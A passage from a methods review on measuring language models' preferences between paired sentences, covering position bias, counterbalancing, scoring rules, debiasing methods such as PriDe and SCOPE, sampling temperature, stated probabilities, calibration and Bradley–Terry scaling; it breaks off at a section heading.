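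Another option is to average the probabilities, as Guda and colleagues do when they combine a model's answers over all orders. In the example, the average of 95% and 27% is 61%. With two options, this picks the same winner as $\Delta$, since two probabilities average more than one half exactly when their log-odds add up to more than zero. But the average understates the strength of the preference. A probability of 61% corresponds to log-odds of 0.45, less than half the true value of 1. Zheng and colleagues saw this flattening when they averaged probabilities over several orders. Either method works for picking a winner, but a researcher who wants to compare the size of the preference with a difference in string probability should average the log-odds.

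Each pair serves as its own control, so the bias can vary between pairs without doing harm. But counterbalancing assumes that the bias on a given pair is the same in both orders. Suppose that $d$ is 1, and that the bias towards A is 2 when the correct sentence comes first but 5 when the incorrect one does. The log-odds for the correct sentence are then 3 and −4, which average −0.5, so the result favours the incorrect sentence. The two measurements are not enough to detect this, because $d$ and the two biases are three unknowns.

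Swapping the sentences also doesn't remove preferences for features of the sentences themselves. If a model favours the longer sentence, or the one with the more familiar name, it will favour that sentence in both positions, and $\Delta$ will include the full preference. Experimenters have to control for such preferences when they choose the stimuli.

### Scoring when only the answers are visible

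Many closed models return only a letter, so for each pair the model can be right in both orders, right in one, or wrong in both. There are three common ways to turn these outcomes into a score.

The researcher can average the two answers, which gives a split pair half a point. A stricter rule requires both answers to be correct and gives a split pair nothing. The researcher can also treat a split pair as a tie. This is the same as averaging if a tie earns half a point, but differs if the researcher reports ties separately or drops them.

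The table shows how four models would score. The last two draw their answers at random and independently.

| Model | Average | Both correct | Right / tied / wrong | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 25 / 50 / 25% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 50% | 0% | 0 / 100 / 0% | Undefined |
| $d = 1$, no bias | 73% | 53% | 53 / 39 / 7% | 88% |
| $d = 1$, $b = 2$ | 61% | 26% | 26 / 71 / 3% | 88% |

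Averaging accuracy over the two presentations cannot distinguish random guessing from always answering "A". The second presentation shows how many pairs the bias affects, but it does not recover any preference the bias has hidden, because the average has the same expected value as the accuracy from a single randomised presentation.

Requiring both answers to be correct separates the guesser from the always-A model. It also lowers the chance level to 25%, which readers used to 50% may overlook. The rule penalises bias heavily. The last two models have the same preference for the correct sentence, but one scores twice as high as the other. The rule suits a researcher who wants to know how often a model gives a dependable answer, but it is a poor measure of which sentences the model prefers.

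Both models score 88% when ties are dropped. The odds of being right twice rather than wrong twice are $e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$, so the bias cancels as it does in the log-odds formula. But 88% is higher than the 73% that an unbiased model would score on one presentation, and for the biased model it is based on only 29% of the pairs. In a real dataset, the remaining pairs would also be the easier ones. Any score that excludes ties should therefore be reported with the number of ties.

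The choice of scoring rule affects measured accuracy even for a good model. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model was right in both orders on 800, right in only one order on 160, and wrong in both on 40. Its accuracy is 88% if the two orders are averaged, 80% if both answers must be correct, and 95% if the 160 split pairs are excluded.

Uncertainty is calculated over the 1,000 pairs rather than the 2,000 answers, because the two answers about each pair are not independent. For this model, the standard error of the averaged score is 0.8 points. Treating the answers as independent would give 0.7, which is slightly too small. A single randomised presentation of each pair would give 1.0.

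### New labels, warnings and copied answers

Preventing the bias by changing the prompt would take less computation. Zheng and colleagues tried several such changes on gpt-3.5-turbo, using MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. The spread is again the spread in recall across the options, in points.

| Prompt | Spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
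| Labels A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Labels a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% | 2.1 | 83.1% |
| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Labels (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 66.5% | 4.0 | 82.4% |
| A to D, with a warning | 6.1 | 66.3% | 3.9 | 84.2% |
| No labels, model writes out its option | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Changing the labels had no consistent effect. Lower-case letters reduced the spread on one test and increased it on the other, while numbers reduced it on both but lowered accuracy by up to two points. Warning the model that the options were in random order, and asking it to consider them fairly, slightly increased the spread on both tests.

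*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reviews later evidence on warnings, including a study by Brucks and Toubia in which a warning also failed. In that study, GPT-4 chose one position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias went away only when the researchers combined the answers to all 32 versions of the prompt.

Having the model write out its chosen option worked well for gpt-3.5-turbo and took one call per question. But the results are from 2023, and Zheng and colleagues didn't recommend removing labels in general. Across their 20 models, removing labels lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a test of common sense. They attributed the drop to scoring the open models by the probability of each option. A researcher who only reads the reply doesn't have to score answers this way.

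The sentences in a pair may differ by a single letter, and a model that chooses "Every child have studied" might correct the verb as it copies the sentence, turning a wrong answer into a right one. The model might also write whichever verb usually follows "Every child", since both sentences begin with those words and its answer isn't settled until it writes "has" or "have". Copying doesn't change the order in which the sentences are presented, so counterbalancing is still needed.

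### Estimating the bias once and subtracting it

If a model's bias were the same on every question, a researcher could measure it on a few and correct for it on the rest. Zheng and colleagues based their method, PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), on this idea. They treat the probability of each label as the product of two parts, one for the label and its position (the prior) and one for the content of the option, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

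With two options, PriDe comes down to simple arithmetic on the log-odds of answering "A":

1. Present a small share of the pairs, such as 5%, in both orders. In the example, the log-odds of "A" are 3 when the correct sentence is there and 1 when it is not.
2. Average them. The result is 2, which is $b$, and it corresponds to a prior probability of 88% for A.
3. Average the priors of all the pairs in the small share.
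4. Present every other pair once and divide the probability of each label by its average prior. For a pair with log-odds of 3, this means subtracting 2, which leaves 1.

No step needs an answer key. With four options, presenting 5% of the questions four times each and the rest once takes 1.15 times as many calls as a single run. With two options, presenting that 5% twice each takes 1.05 times as many.

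PriDe removed part of the bias with this little extra computation. On MMLU, it reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's spread from 5.5 points to 2.8, while presenting every question in four orders reduced it to 1.1. On ARC, the average reduction across the 20 models was 5.6 points with PriDe and 8.6 with four orders. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points with PriDe and 5.7 with four orders. PriDe increased the spread on both tests for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had little bias to begin with.

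Subtracting the average bias can fail when the bias varies between pairs. If the average bias is 2 but one pair has a bias of only 0.5, the log-odds with the correct sentence at A are 1.5. Subtracting 2 gives −0.5, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Buchanan and Foster found that one model's bias changed direction between two sets of portfolio pairs, which suggests that this is a real risk. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over reasonably well from one exam subject to another, but they advise estimating them again when the material changes.

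PriDe also needs the probability of each label on every question. Since gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide these probabilities at the time, Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt. For 300 sentence pairs this would take 31,500 answers, whereas presenting every pair in both orders would take 600. PriDe saves money only where the interface returns log-probabilities, and there the researcher can usually afford the second order anyway. Other corrections that adjust label probabilities also need them, so Didenko and colleagues conclude that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text.

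Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, estimated the prior from one answer per question. Their questions had two options, with the correct answer placed at random, and they grouped the questions by whether that answer was A or B. They used how often a model said "A" in each group to approximate its probability of saying "A" with the options in each order. If a model says "A" on 92% of the questions where A is correct and 16% of those where B is, the log-odds are 2.44 and −1.66. These average 0.39, so the prior for A is about 60%. By this method, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral leaned clearly towards A, but GPT-4 and ChatGLM did not.

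This is a useful check on existing data collected with randomised order, and it requires no further data. It needs an answer key and two groups of similar difficulty, and it corrects only the overall accuracy. It also treats differences between questions as if they were chance variation on a single question. If a model answers "A" to everything, both frequencies are 100% and the log-odds are infinite, so the method fails.

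Researchers who run an open model have further choices. Guda and colleagues fine-tuned models to give the same answer in every order, which reduced their permutation bias metric by an average of 58%. This is awkward for studying a model's judgments, because the fine-tuned model is not quite the model under study. They also stored the model's processing of the question and reused it for each order, which saved up to 54.4% of the tokens needed to vote over all orders. With only two orders the saving must be below half, and for a prompt with 60 tokens of instructions and 40 tokens of options it would be 30%.

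### Placing the correct answer where the model rarely looks

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) estimate each model's position bias and use it to rearrange the test instead of correcting the answers. They remove the labels and give each model 1,000 prompts with no content, such as a request to pick one of several random strings of letters. Let $p_i$ be the share of choices that go to position $i$. They then put the correct answer in position $i$ with a probability proportional to $1/p_i$, so it appears most often in the positions the model chooses least.

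The purpose is to limit lucky answers. With $n$ options, a model that ignores the content and chooses position $i$ with probability $p_i$ will be right with probability

$$\ell = \frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

With two options, a model's chance of being right by luck under SCOPE is 50% only if the model has no position bias. If it picks the first option 80% of the time, SCOPE puts the correct option first only 20% of the time, and the chance of being right by luck is 32%.

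SCOPE overcorrects for position bias in sentence pairs. If all the bias in the earlier model with $d = 1$ and $b = 2$ were for the first position, the model would choose the first option in 88% of the empty prompts, so SCOPE would put the correct sentence first only 12% of the time. The model's accuracy would be 35%, well below chance, although it prefers the correct sentence and would score 73% without the bias. The bound on $\ell$ is mathematically correct, but a low score under SCOPE can result from ignorance, bias or both. The bound also assumes that a model has the same bias on real questions as on empty ones, and Moore and colleagues' results with small models give reason to doubt that.

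A second part of SCOPE moves the wrong option most similar to the correct one further away from it. With only two options, the wrong one must take the remaining position, so this part has no effect.

The experiments leave the benefit uncertain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a common-sense test, the number of questions answered correctly all five times rose from 96 to 104 according to the paper's text, but from 337 to 398 according to its table. The number answered wrongly all five times also rose, from 34 to 59.

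An experiment that Jeong and colleagues ran beforehand raises a larger doubt. Removing the labels or randomising the order, each on its own, lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU by no more than three points. When they did both, all four models they tested fell to between 23% and 26%, about what guessing would give. They interpret these scores as the models' true knowledge without the help of bias. But Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85% to 26%, and no plausible position bias could have supplied that many correct answers. It seems much more likely that they made a mistake in matching the shuffled options to the answer key, which would produce scores like these.

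SCOPE needs 1,000 extra calls per model, whatever the size of the test. For 300 pairs that makes 1,300 calls, more than twice the 600 it takes to show every pair in both orders.

### Pretesting the prompt

Some prompts produce more bias than others, and a small trial can identify them before the main run. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes such a trial for a software package that has language models compare pieces of student writing. The trial used five prompt templates and 15 model settings from 2025, some with reasoning and some without. Twenty short texts gave 190 pairs, and each model compared every pair in both orders, so testing all five templates took 1,900 calls per model setting.

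The same text won in both orders in 77% to 95% of pairs. Reversals still occurred even though all five templates included some form of instruction to disregard the order. Because there was no template without it, we don't know how many reversals the instruction prevented, if any.

The best template depended on the model. Kimi-K2 was consistent on 94% of pairs with the fourth template, its best result, while Qwen3 was consistent on 77% with the same template, its worst. Reasoning did not reliably improve consistency either. GPT-5.1 was less consistent with reasoning on four templates and equally consistent on the other. Templates therefore need to be tested again for each new model or model setting.

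A balanced share of choices for the first text can hide many reversals, as can a balanced share of A answers. With the fifth template, DeepSeek-R1 chose the first text 49.7% of the time but reversed its decision on 15% of pairs. With the fourth template, Qwen3 chose the first text 38% of the time and reversed its decision on 23% of pairs, which implies that it picked the second text both times on all 44 reversed pairs.

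A significance test doesn't settle whether a model has position bias, as pairwiseLLM warns. The appropriate test uses only the reversed pairs and checks whether one position wins more of them than chance would allow. If a model reverses 19 of 190 pairs, and the first position wins 14 of those and the second wins 5, the two-sided p-value is 0.06. Reading that result as "no bias" would ignore the uneven split.

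### A protocol, and what to report

The table compares the cost of the main methods for a test of 300 sentence pairs.

| Method | What it needs | Answers for 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One order, exactly balanced | Text | 300 |
| One order, bias estimated from answer frequencies | Text and an answer key | 300 |
| PriDe with 5% of pairs in both orders | Label probabilities | 315 |
| Both orders | Text; label probabilities if available | 600 |
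| Both orders with both label assignments | Text; label probabilities if available | 1,200 |
| SCOPE | Text and an answer key | 1,300 |
| PriDe with 100 sampled answers per prompt | Text | 31,500 |

Showing both orders is the best default. It needs no answer key, doesn't assume that the bias is constant across pairs, and works with any model that can return a letter. It also seems a better use of money than repeated sampling in a single order. Didenko and colleagues report an earlier comparison in which, at equal cost, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments 62.5% of the time with swapped orders and 60.9% without. That difference is small, but ChatGPT's agreement was also higher with swapped orders, by about three points.

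A study of sentence pairs could proceed as follows:

1. Choose labels that do not occur in the sentences, and fix the rule for reading replies before seeing any.
2. Try two or three prompts on about 100 spare pairs in both orders, using the same model and reasoning setting as the main test. Repeat some prompts exactly, to learn how many answers change by chance.
3. Run every test pair in both orders, each in a new conversation so that the model cannot see its earlier answer.
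4. If the interface returns the log-probabilities of both labels, calculate the order-averaged log-odds for each pair. Otherwise, record whether the model was right twice, once or not at all.
5. If the budget allows only one order, balance the correct sentence exactly between A and B within each type of item, and use the same arrangement for every model.
6. If the bias itself is of interest, list B before A in some of the prompts, so that label and position vary separately.

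The main result should be the three counts, since readers can work out every other score from them. A report might say, "Of 300 pairs, the model was right in both orders on 240, in only one order on 48, and in neither on 12. On 36 of the 48, it answered A both times." These counts give an accuracy of 88% by averaging over the two orders, or 80% if both answers must be correct, and they show that the bias is mostly towards A. A researcher with log-probabilities should also publish the log-odds for each order separately, because the average doesn't show how far apart they were.

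Readers also need the exact prompt, the model version and date, the temperature and reasoning settings, and how many answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. A pair with only one usable answer is neither a success in both orders nor a split, so it is simplest to put such pairs in a fourth category and report the number of unusable replies for each order. If a model refuses more often when the ungrammatical sentence comes first, dropping the affected pairs would bring back an order effect that the design had removed.

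## From single answers to graded likelihoods

When a model picks the same sentence in both orders, its choice shows which sentence it rates as more likely, but not by how much. If the interface returns log-probabilities for the labels, the log-odds averaged over the two orders already measure that difference. Otherwise, a researcher can repeat the question and count the answers, ask the model to write a probability, or have it compare each sentence with several others and fit all the choices to one scale.

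### Repeating the question

Suppose a model chooses sentence $S$ in $k$ of $n$ separate requests, so that its choice rate is $\hat p = k/n$. If the answers are independent, the standard errors of the rate and of its log-odds are approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}\!\left(\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}}$$

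If the model chooses $S$ in 90 of 100 replies, the rate is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. The log-odds are $\log 9$, or 2.20, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{9}$, or about 0.33. A 95% interval for the odds runs from roughly 5 to 1 to 17 to 1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies.

| Choice rate in 100 replies | Error of the rate | Log-odds | Error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
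| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.01 |

As the rate approaches 1, the error in the rate shrinks, but the error in its log-odds grows. Researchers need the log-odds to compare preferences with string probabilities, so strong preferences are the hardest to measure.

If all 100 replies agree, the formulas fail because they give the rate an error of zero and the log-odds an infinite value. The researcher can still put a limit on $r$, the true rate of contrary answers. The chance of seeing none in 100 replies is $(1-r)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is 0.0295. A hundred identical replies therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that contrary answers make up less than about 3%, or that the log-odds are above 3.5. The preference could be 50 to 1 or a million to 1. Measuring a preference of 1,000 to 1 as precisely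 as the 90% rate above would take about 9,000 replies.

Sampling is better for ranking many items than for measuring one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used sampling to estimate the next-token probabilities of OLMo-7B, an open model. The estimates' correlation with the real values was 0.71 with one sample per text, 0.85 with 4 and 0.92 with 16. But the estimate of a rate near 0.5 still has a standard error of 0.125 after 16 samples, so any one estimate could be far off.

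As with single answers, the researcher should use both orders, here with half the replies in each, and start a new conversation every time.

### Temperature and fixed settings

The choice rate depends on the sampling temperature. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives the relation for a temperature of $1/n$, at which each option's chance is proportional to the $n$th power of its original probability. With two options, and a single token that decides between them, any temperature $T$ simply divides the log-odds:

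$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that chooses $S$ 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose it 88% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.25. At zero it would always choose $S$, so repeated sampling couldn't show how strongly the model favors it. Liu and Reiter sampled at 0.5, so the choice rates they compared with people's were more extreme than the models' probabilities at a temperature of 1. The distances they measured between models and people might have been different at another temperature.

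*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that commercial models sometimes give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. These differences do not follow the formula, so a researcher shouldn't use them to estimate a preference.

Another common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, a model that gives A a probability of 0.95 can never answer B, so all 100 replies would be A. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of how models play matching pennies, notes that disabling this setting leaves the full distribution in place.

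Users of several leading models can no longer control either setting. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning, which rules them out entirely for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports them, and including them in a request has no effect. A researcher who asks for a temperature of zero might therefore not notice that the model is using another value.

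If the provider's temperature is unknown but constant, and the model answers without reasoning, all the log-odds are off by the same factor. The researcher can still conclude, for example, that the preference on one pair is twice as strong as on another. The researcher can't safely compare the strength of preferences between two models, because their temperatures may differ.

### Reasoning that differs between runs

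A reasoning model may take a different route to its answer in each run. The choice rate then estimates a sum over all the routes:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{A} \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is one possible course of reasoning, including any part the user never sees. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines the same kind of quantity more generally, by grouping all of a model's possible outputs into categories and adding up the probabilities in each.

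Suppose the reasoning favours A in 90% of runs and B in the rest, and the model nearly always gives the answer its reasoning favours. The choice rate for A will be about 0.90, even though the answer is almost certain once the reasoning in each run is finished. The label log-probabilities at the end of a single run would imply odds of perhaps 1,000 to 1 for whichever answer that run reached. The choice rate measures how often the reasoning favours A, which may depend on what the model happens to consider first.

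Temperature no longer has a simple effect either. It affects how every token in the reasoning is sampled, so lowering it could make either answer more common.

### Asking for a probability

A stated probability needs only one reply. The prompt might read:

> Below are two short texts, A and B. Give the probability that each is the more likely text. The two numbers must sum to 1. Reply only in the form {"A": number, "B": number}.

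With this wording, the question is how sure the model is about which text is likelier. Another prompt could be about how often a reader would meet A rather than B. If A is certainly but only slightly likelier than B, the right answer is close to 1 for the first question and perhaps 0.55 for the second. In a prompt, "the probability of A" alone could mean either of these, or the tiny probability of the text itself.

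*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used stated probabilities on a large scale. In this benchmark, models choose among fixed options in tasks such as detecting phishing, checking facts and forecasting prices. The researchers told each closed model to reply only with a probability for every allowed option, and to make the probabilities for each question sum to 1. The replies were in JSON, and any omitted option counted as zero.

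They divided each number by the total, in case the numbers did not sum to 1. For example, a reply of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B becomes 0.73 and 0.27.

For open models they used a different prompt, which presented one question with labelled options and asked for only the label. They read the log-probability $z_k$ of each label at the point where the answer begins, and converted these values into probabilities that sum to 1:

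$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

They switched off reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. A third group was decision models, such as Jev, which return a probability for each option without writing text.

Chen and colleagues scored the probabilities by accuracy and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the options, so lower is better. With two options, a probability of 0.9 for the right answer scores 0.02, an even split scores 0.5, and a probability of 0.9 for the wrong answer scores 1.62. The results below are averages over 87 tasks with 78,362 questions.

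| Model | Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Written | 81.1% | 0.232 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written | 80.1% | 0.282 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Written | 71.2% | 0.461 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Label tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Label tokens | 70.2% | 0.391 |
| Jev 1.13 | Returned directly | 72.6% | 0.349 |
| GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Decisions API | Returned directly | 68.6% | 0.424 |

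Neither written nor label-token probabilities are better in every case. GPT-6 Luna's written probabilities scored slightly better than Gemma's label-token probabilities and clearly worse than Qwen's. These comparisons differ in both model and method, since no model in the study gave both kinds of probability. The two rows for GPT-6 Luna come closest to isolating the method. OpenAI's Decisions API, which was in public beta in October 2026, returned better probabilities from GPT-6 Luna than the model gave in writing, but the API's top choices were right less often.

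The probabilities a model assigns to label tokens can be extremely overconfident. Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but its accuracy was 73.9%. Even if all its less confident answers were wrong, at least roughly 15% of the near-certain ones must have been wrong too. Repeated sampling would not help much, because at a probability of 0.999, a hundred replies would all agree about nine times in ten.

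Reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B more overconfident. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but the average probability it gave its chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. As with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, the label may have followed from the conclusion the model had already written.

Chen and colleagues drew only one reply per request, so their results don't show how much the written numbers would vary across repeated requests. Most of their questions also have a correct answer, which many pairs of plausible sentences lack. A better guide to such pairs is the 4,425 requests whose reference is a distribution, such as the share of 100 annotators who chose each label.

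### Calibrating stated probabilities

Stated probabilities are well calibrated if answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability. It takes each group's gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, then averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

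Good calibration is not enough to grade sentence pairs. A model that writes 0.75 for every choice and is right on 75% of them has a calibration error of zero, but it gives easy and hard pairs the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether correct answers get higher numbers than incorrect ones.

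In early work, chat models asked for a probability for every label did not always give numbers that summed to 1. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, tested Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral on three classification tasks with 2, 6 and 60 labels. On the two smaller tasks, the probabilities summed to 1 over 95% of the time for both Claude models, and 75% and 74% of the time for Mixtral. With 60 labels, Mixtral's probabilities summed to 1 58% of the time.

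Unless the prompt asked for more detail, the models mostly used the eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Asking Claude 3 for two decimals spread the numbers out, but on two film reviews it also moved the probability of a positive review from 0.9 to 0.15. Round numbers are a particular problem at the ends of the scale, because a stated probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

To improve calibration, Wang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities after the model has stated them and is unrelated to sampling temperature. With two options, it divides the log-odds of the stated probability by a constant $\tau$, which the researcher chooses using questions with known answers. On film reviews, the best $\tau$ for Mixtral was 1.39, which turns a stated 0.95 into 0.89. For Claude 3 it was 0.64, which turns 0.95 into 0.99, so Claude's stated probabilities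 were too close to 0.5. The correction reduced calibration error from 3.4 to 1.8 points for Mixtral and from 5.2 to 1.0 for Claude 3.

They took logarithms first because the standard conversion formula is meant for scores rather than probabilities. It turns probabilities of 0 and 1 into 0.27 and 0.73, which flattens the distribution. In their appendix, though, scaling the probabilities directly gave lower average calibration error for both Claude models and only slightly higher error for Mixtral. They reject that method as theoretically incorrect. It may have worked well because it turns a stated zero into a small positive number, while taking logarithms first keeps it close to zero.

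With two options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the stated probabilities, so it cannot separate easy pairs from hard ones when the model gives both the same probability. It also needs an answer key, and a value of $\tau$ that suits film reviews may not suit sentence pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested label order by giving Claude 3 the six emotion labels in the original order, in reverse and in three random orders. Average accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 54.0% in the main experiment, and they describe the effect of order as modest. However, individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. The reported spread is also hard to interpret, because they call the figures variances, and a variance of 0.004 for accuracy would mean a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

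Later work has improved the prompts but not removed the problem. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that asking for a full distribution gave better calibration than asking for one confidence number, which tended to be too high. With two options, one probability determines the other, so any advantage would have to come from making the model consider the alternative. *CaliDist* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence according to how it responds to distracting text. This improved stated probabilities in every test on open models, but on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash it helped stated probabilities less than log-probabilities.

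*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model with well-calibrated token probabilities won't necessarily write well-calibrated probabilities in its answers, and vice versa.

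### Fitting many choices to one scale

A researcher can also measure strength by comparing each sentence with several others. The Bradley–Terry model gives each sentence $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the choice rate:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

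Suppose a model chooses sentence X over sentence Y at a rate of 0.73, and Y over sentence Z at a rate of 0.88. The log-odds are about 1.0 and 2.0, so X should be 3.0 above Z on the scale, and the model should choose X over Z at a rate of 0.95. Multiplying the odds, 2.7 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, gives the same result, about 20 to 1.

Suppose the measured rate for X over Z is only 0.80. Its log-odds are 1.4, which is 1.6 below the prediction. If each of the three rates comes from 100 replies, the standard error of this gap is 0.46, so the gap is 3.5 standard errors and chance is unlikely to explain it. With 20 replies per pair, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

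Fitting software returns scores even when the choices do not fit a single scale. For the rates 0.73, 0.88 and 0.80, the best-fitting scale predicts 0.65, 0.80 and 0.88, missing each by 8 percentage points. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing inconsistent choices onto one scale can distort the ranking. Researchers should therefore publish the measured rates beside the fitted ones.

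Checking the fit requires at least three sentences. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, $n$ sentences have $n(n-1)/2$ choice rates but only $n-1$ free scores, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted rates. Two sentences have one rate and one free score, so the fit is always perfect. Three sentences have one more rate than free scores, and 50 have 1,176 more.

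The fit also needs some disagreement among the choices. If a model always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the best-fitting scores move infinitely far apart, so the researcher learns the order but not the distances. Handling ties requires the Davidson model, an extension that adds a parameter for them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that any position bias in the choices carries over to the scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which used such scores to place texts on a scale, points out that the usual fitting method also treats all comparisons as independent.

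### When no single scale fits

The Bradley–Terry formula is only one way to turn a difference in scores into a choice rate. A weaker condition holds for every model in which each item has a fixed score and the noise is independent, with the same distribution for all items. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, each at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates, which is 0.88 in the example. A rate of 0.90 would satisfy this condition but not match the Bradley–Terry prediction, and a rate of 0.80 would violate both. But with 100 replies per pair, 0.80 is only about 1.6 standard errors below 0.88, so it is much weaker evidence against all single-scale models of this kind than against Bradley–Terry alone.

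Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this weaker condition on seven open models. The models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50: jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people in moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The prompts used four wordings, both orders and random labels. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

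In nearly every test, the choices violated the condition more than sampling noise would explain. This result held for all models and tasks when each combination of wording and order was analyzed separately, so neither label and position bias nor changes of wording can explain it.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose that a model ranks the three sentences from the example 100 times and gives the order X, Y, Z in 61 runs; Y, X, Z in 19; Z, X, Y in 12; and Y, Z, X in 8. It then chooses X over Y in 73 runs, Y over Z in 88 and X over Z in 80, the same rates that no single scale could fit. Such a mixture could arise if the model reasons differently from run to run.

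In most cases, mixtures predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single scale, but the gain was small or absent for jokes and cities. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the separate rankings, and that correlated noise could look similar. Some inconsistencies come from particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one.

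According to earlier work reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), close comparisons are the most likely to be inconsistent. This matters for sentence likelihood because researchers often want fine distinctions between plausible sentences. None of the four tasks in Chawla and colleagues' experiment involved sentence likelihood, so a study of sentences needs its own consistency check.

### Why these numbers are not ratios of string probabilities

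It is tempting to read a choice rate of 0.90 as showing that one sentence is nine times as probable as the other. That would be true only if the model chose each sentence in proportion to its string probability:

$$P(\text{choose } s_1) = \frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_1) + P(s_2)}$$

A chat model doesn't have to follow this rule. The left side is the probability of a reply such as "A" after a prompt that contains both sentences. The right side uses the probabilities of the sentences without any question. If the log-probabilities of two sentences are −40 and −47, the first is about 1,100 times as probable as the second, and the rule would give a choice rate of 0.999. But the model could choose the first sentence in only 90 of 100 replies, or in 50. Lowering the sampling temperature would also change the choice rate, but not the ratio of string probabilities, which researchers compute from the model's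 original distribution.

A stated probability is further removed from string probability. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a stated probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Two pairs of answers with the same stated probabilities might have string-probability ratios of 3 and 3 million.

Bradley–Terry scores are estimated from choices, so they have the same limitation, but they allow a useful test. Differences in log-probability always add up exactly:

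$$\log\frac{P(X)}{P(Z)} = \log\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} + \log\frac{P(Y)}{P(Z)}$$

If a model's choice log-odds were proportional to these differences, its choices would fit a single Bradley–Terry scale. A reliably measured choice rate of 0.80 where the scale predicts 0.95 would therefore show that the log-odds are not proportional to the differences. A good fit would not prove that they are, because a model that judged the sentences by plausibility or length could also place them on a single scale.

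## How accurate prompted judgments are beside computed probabilities

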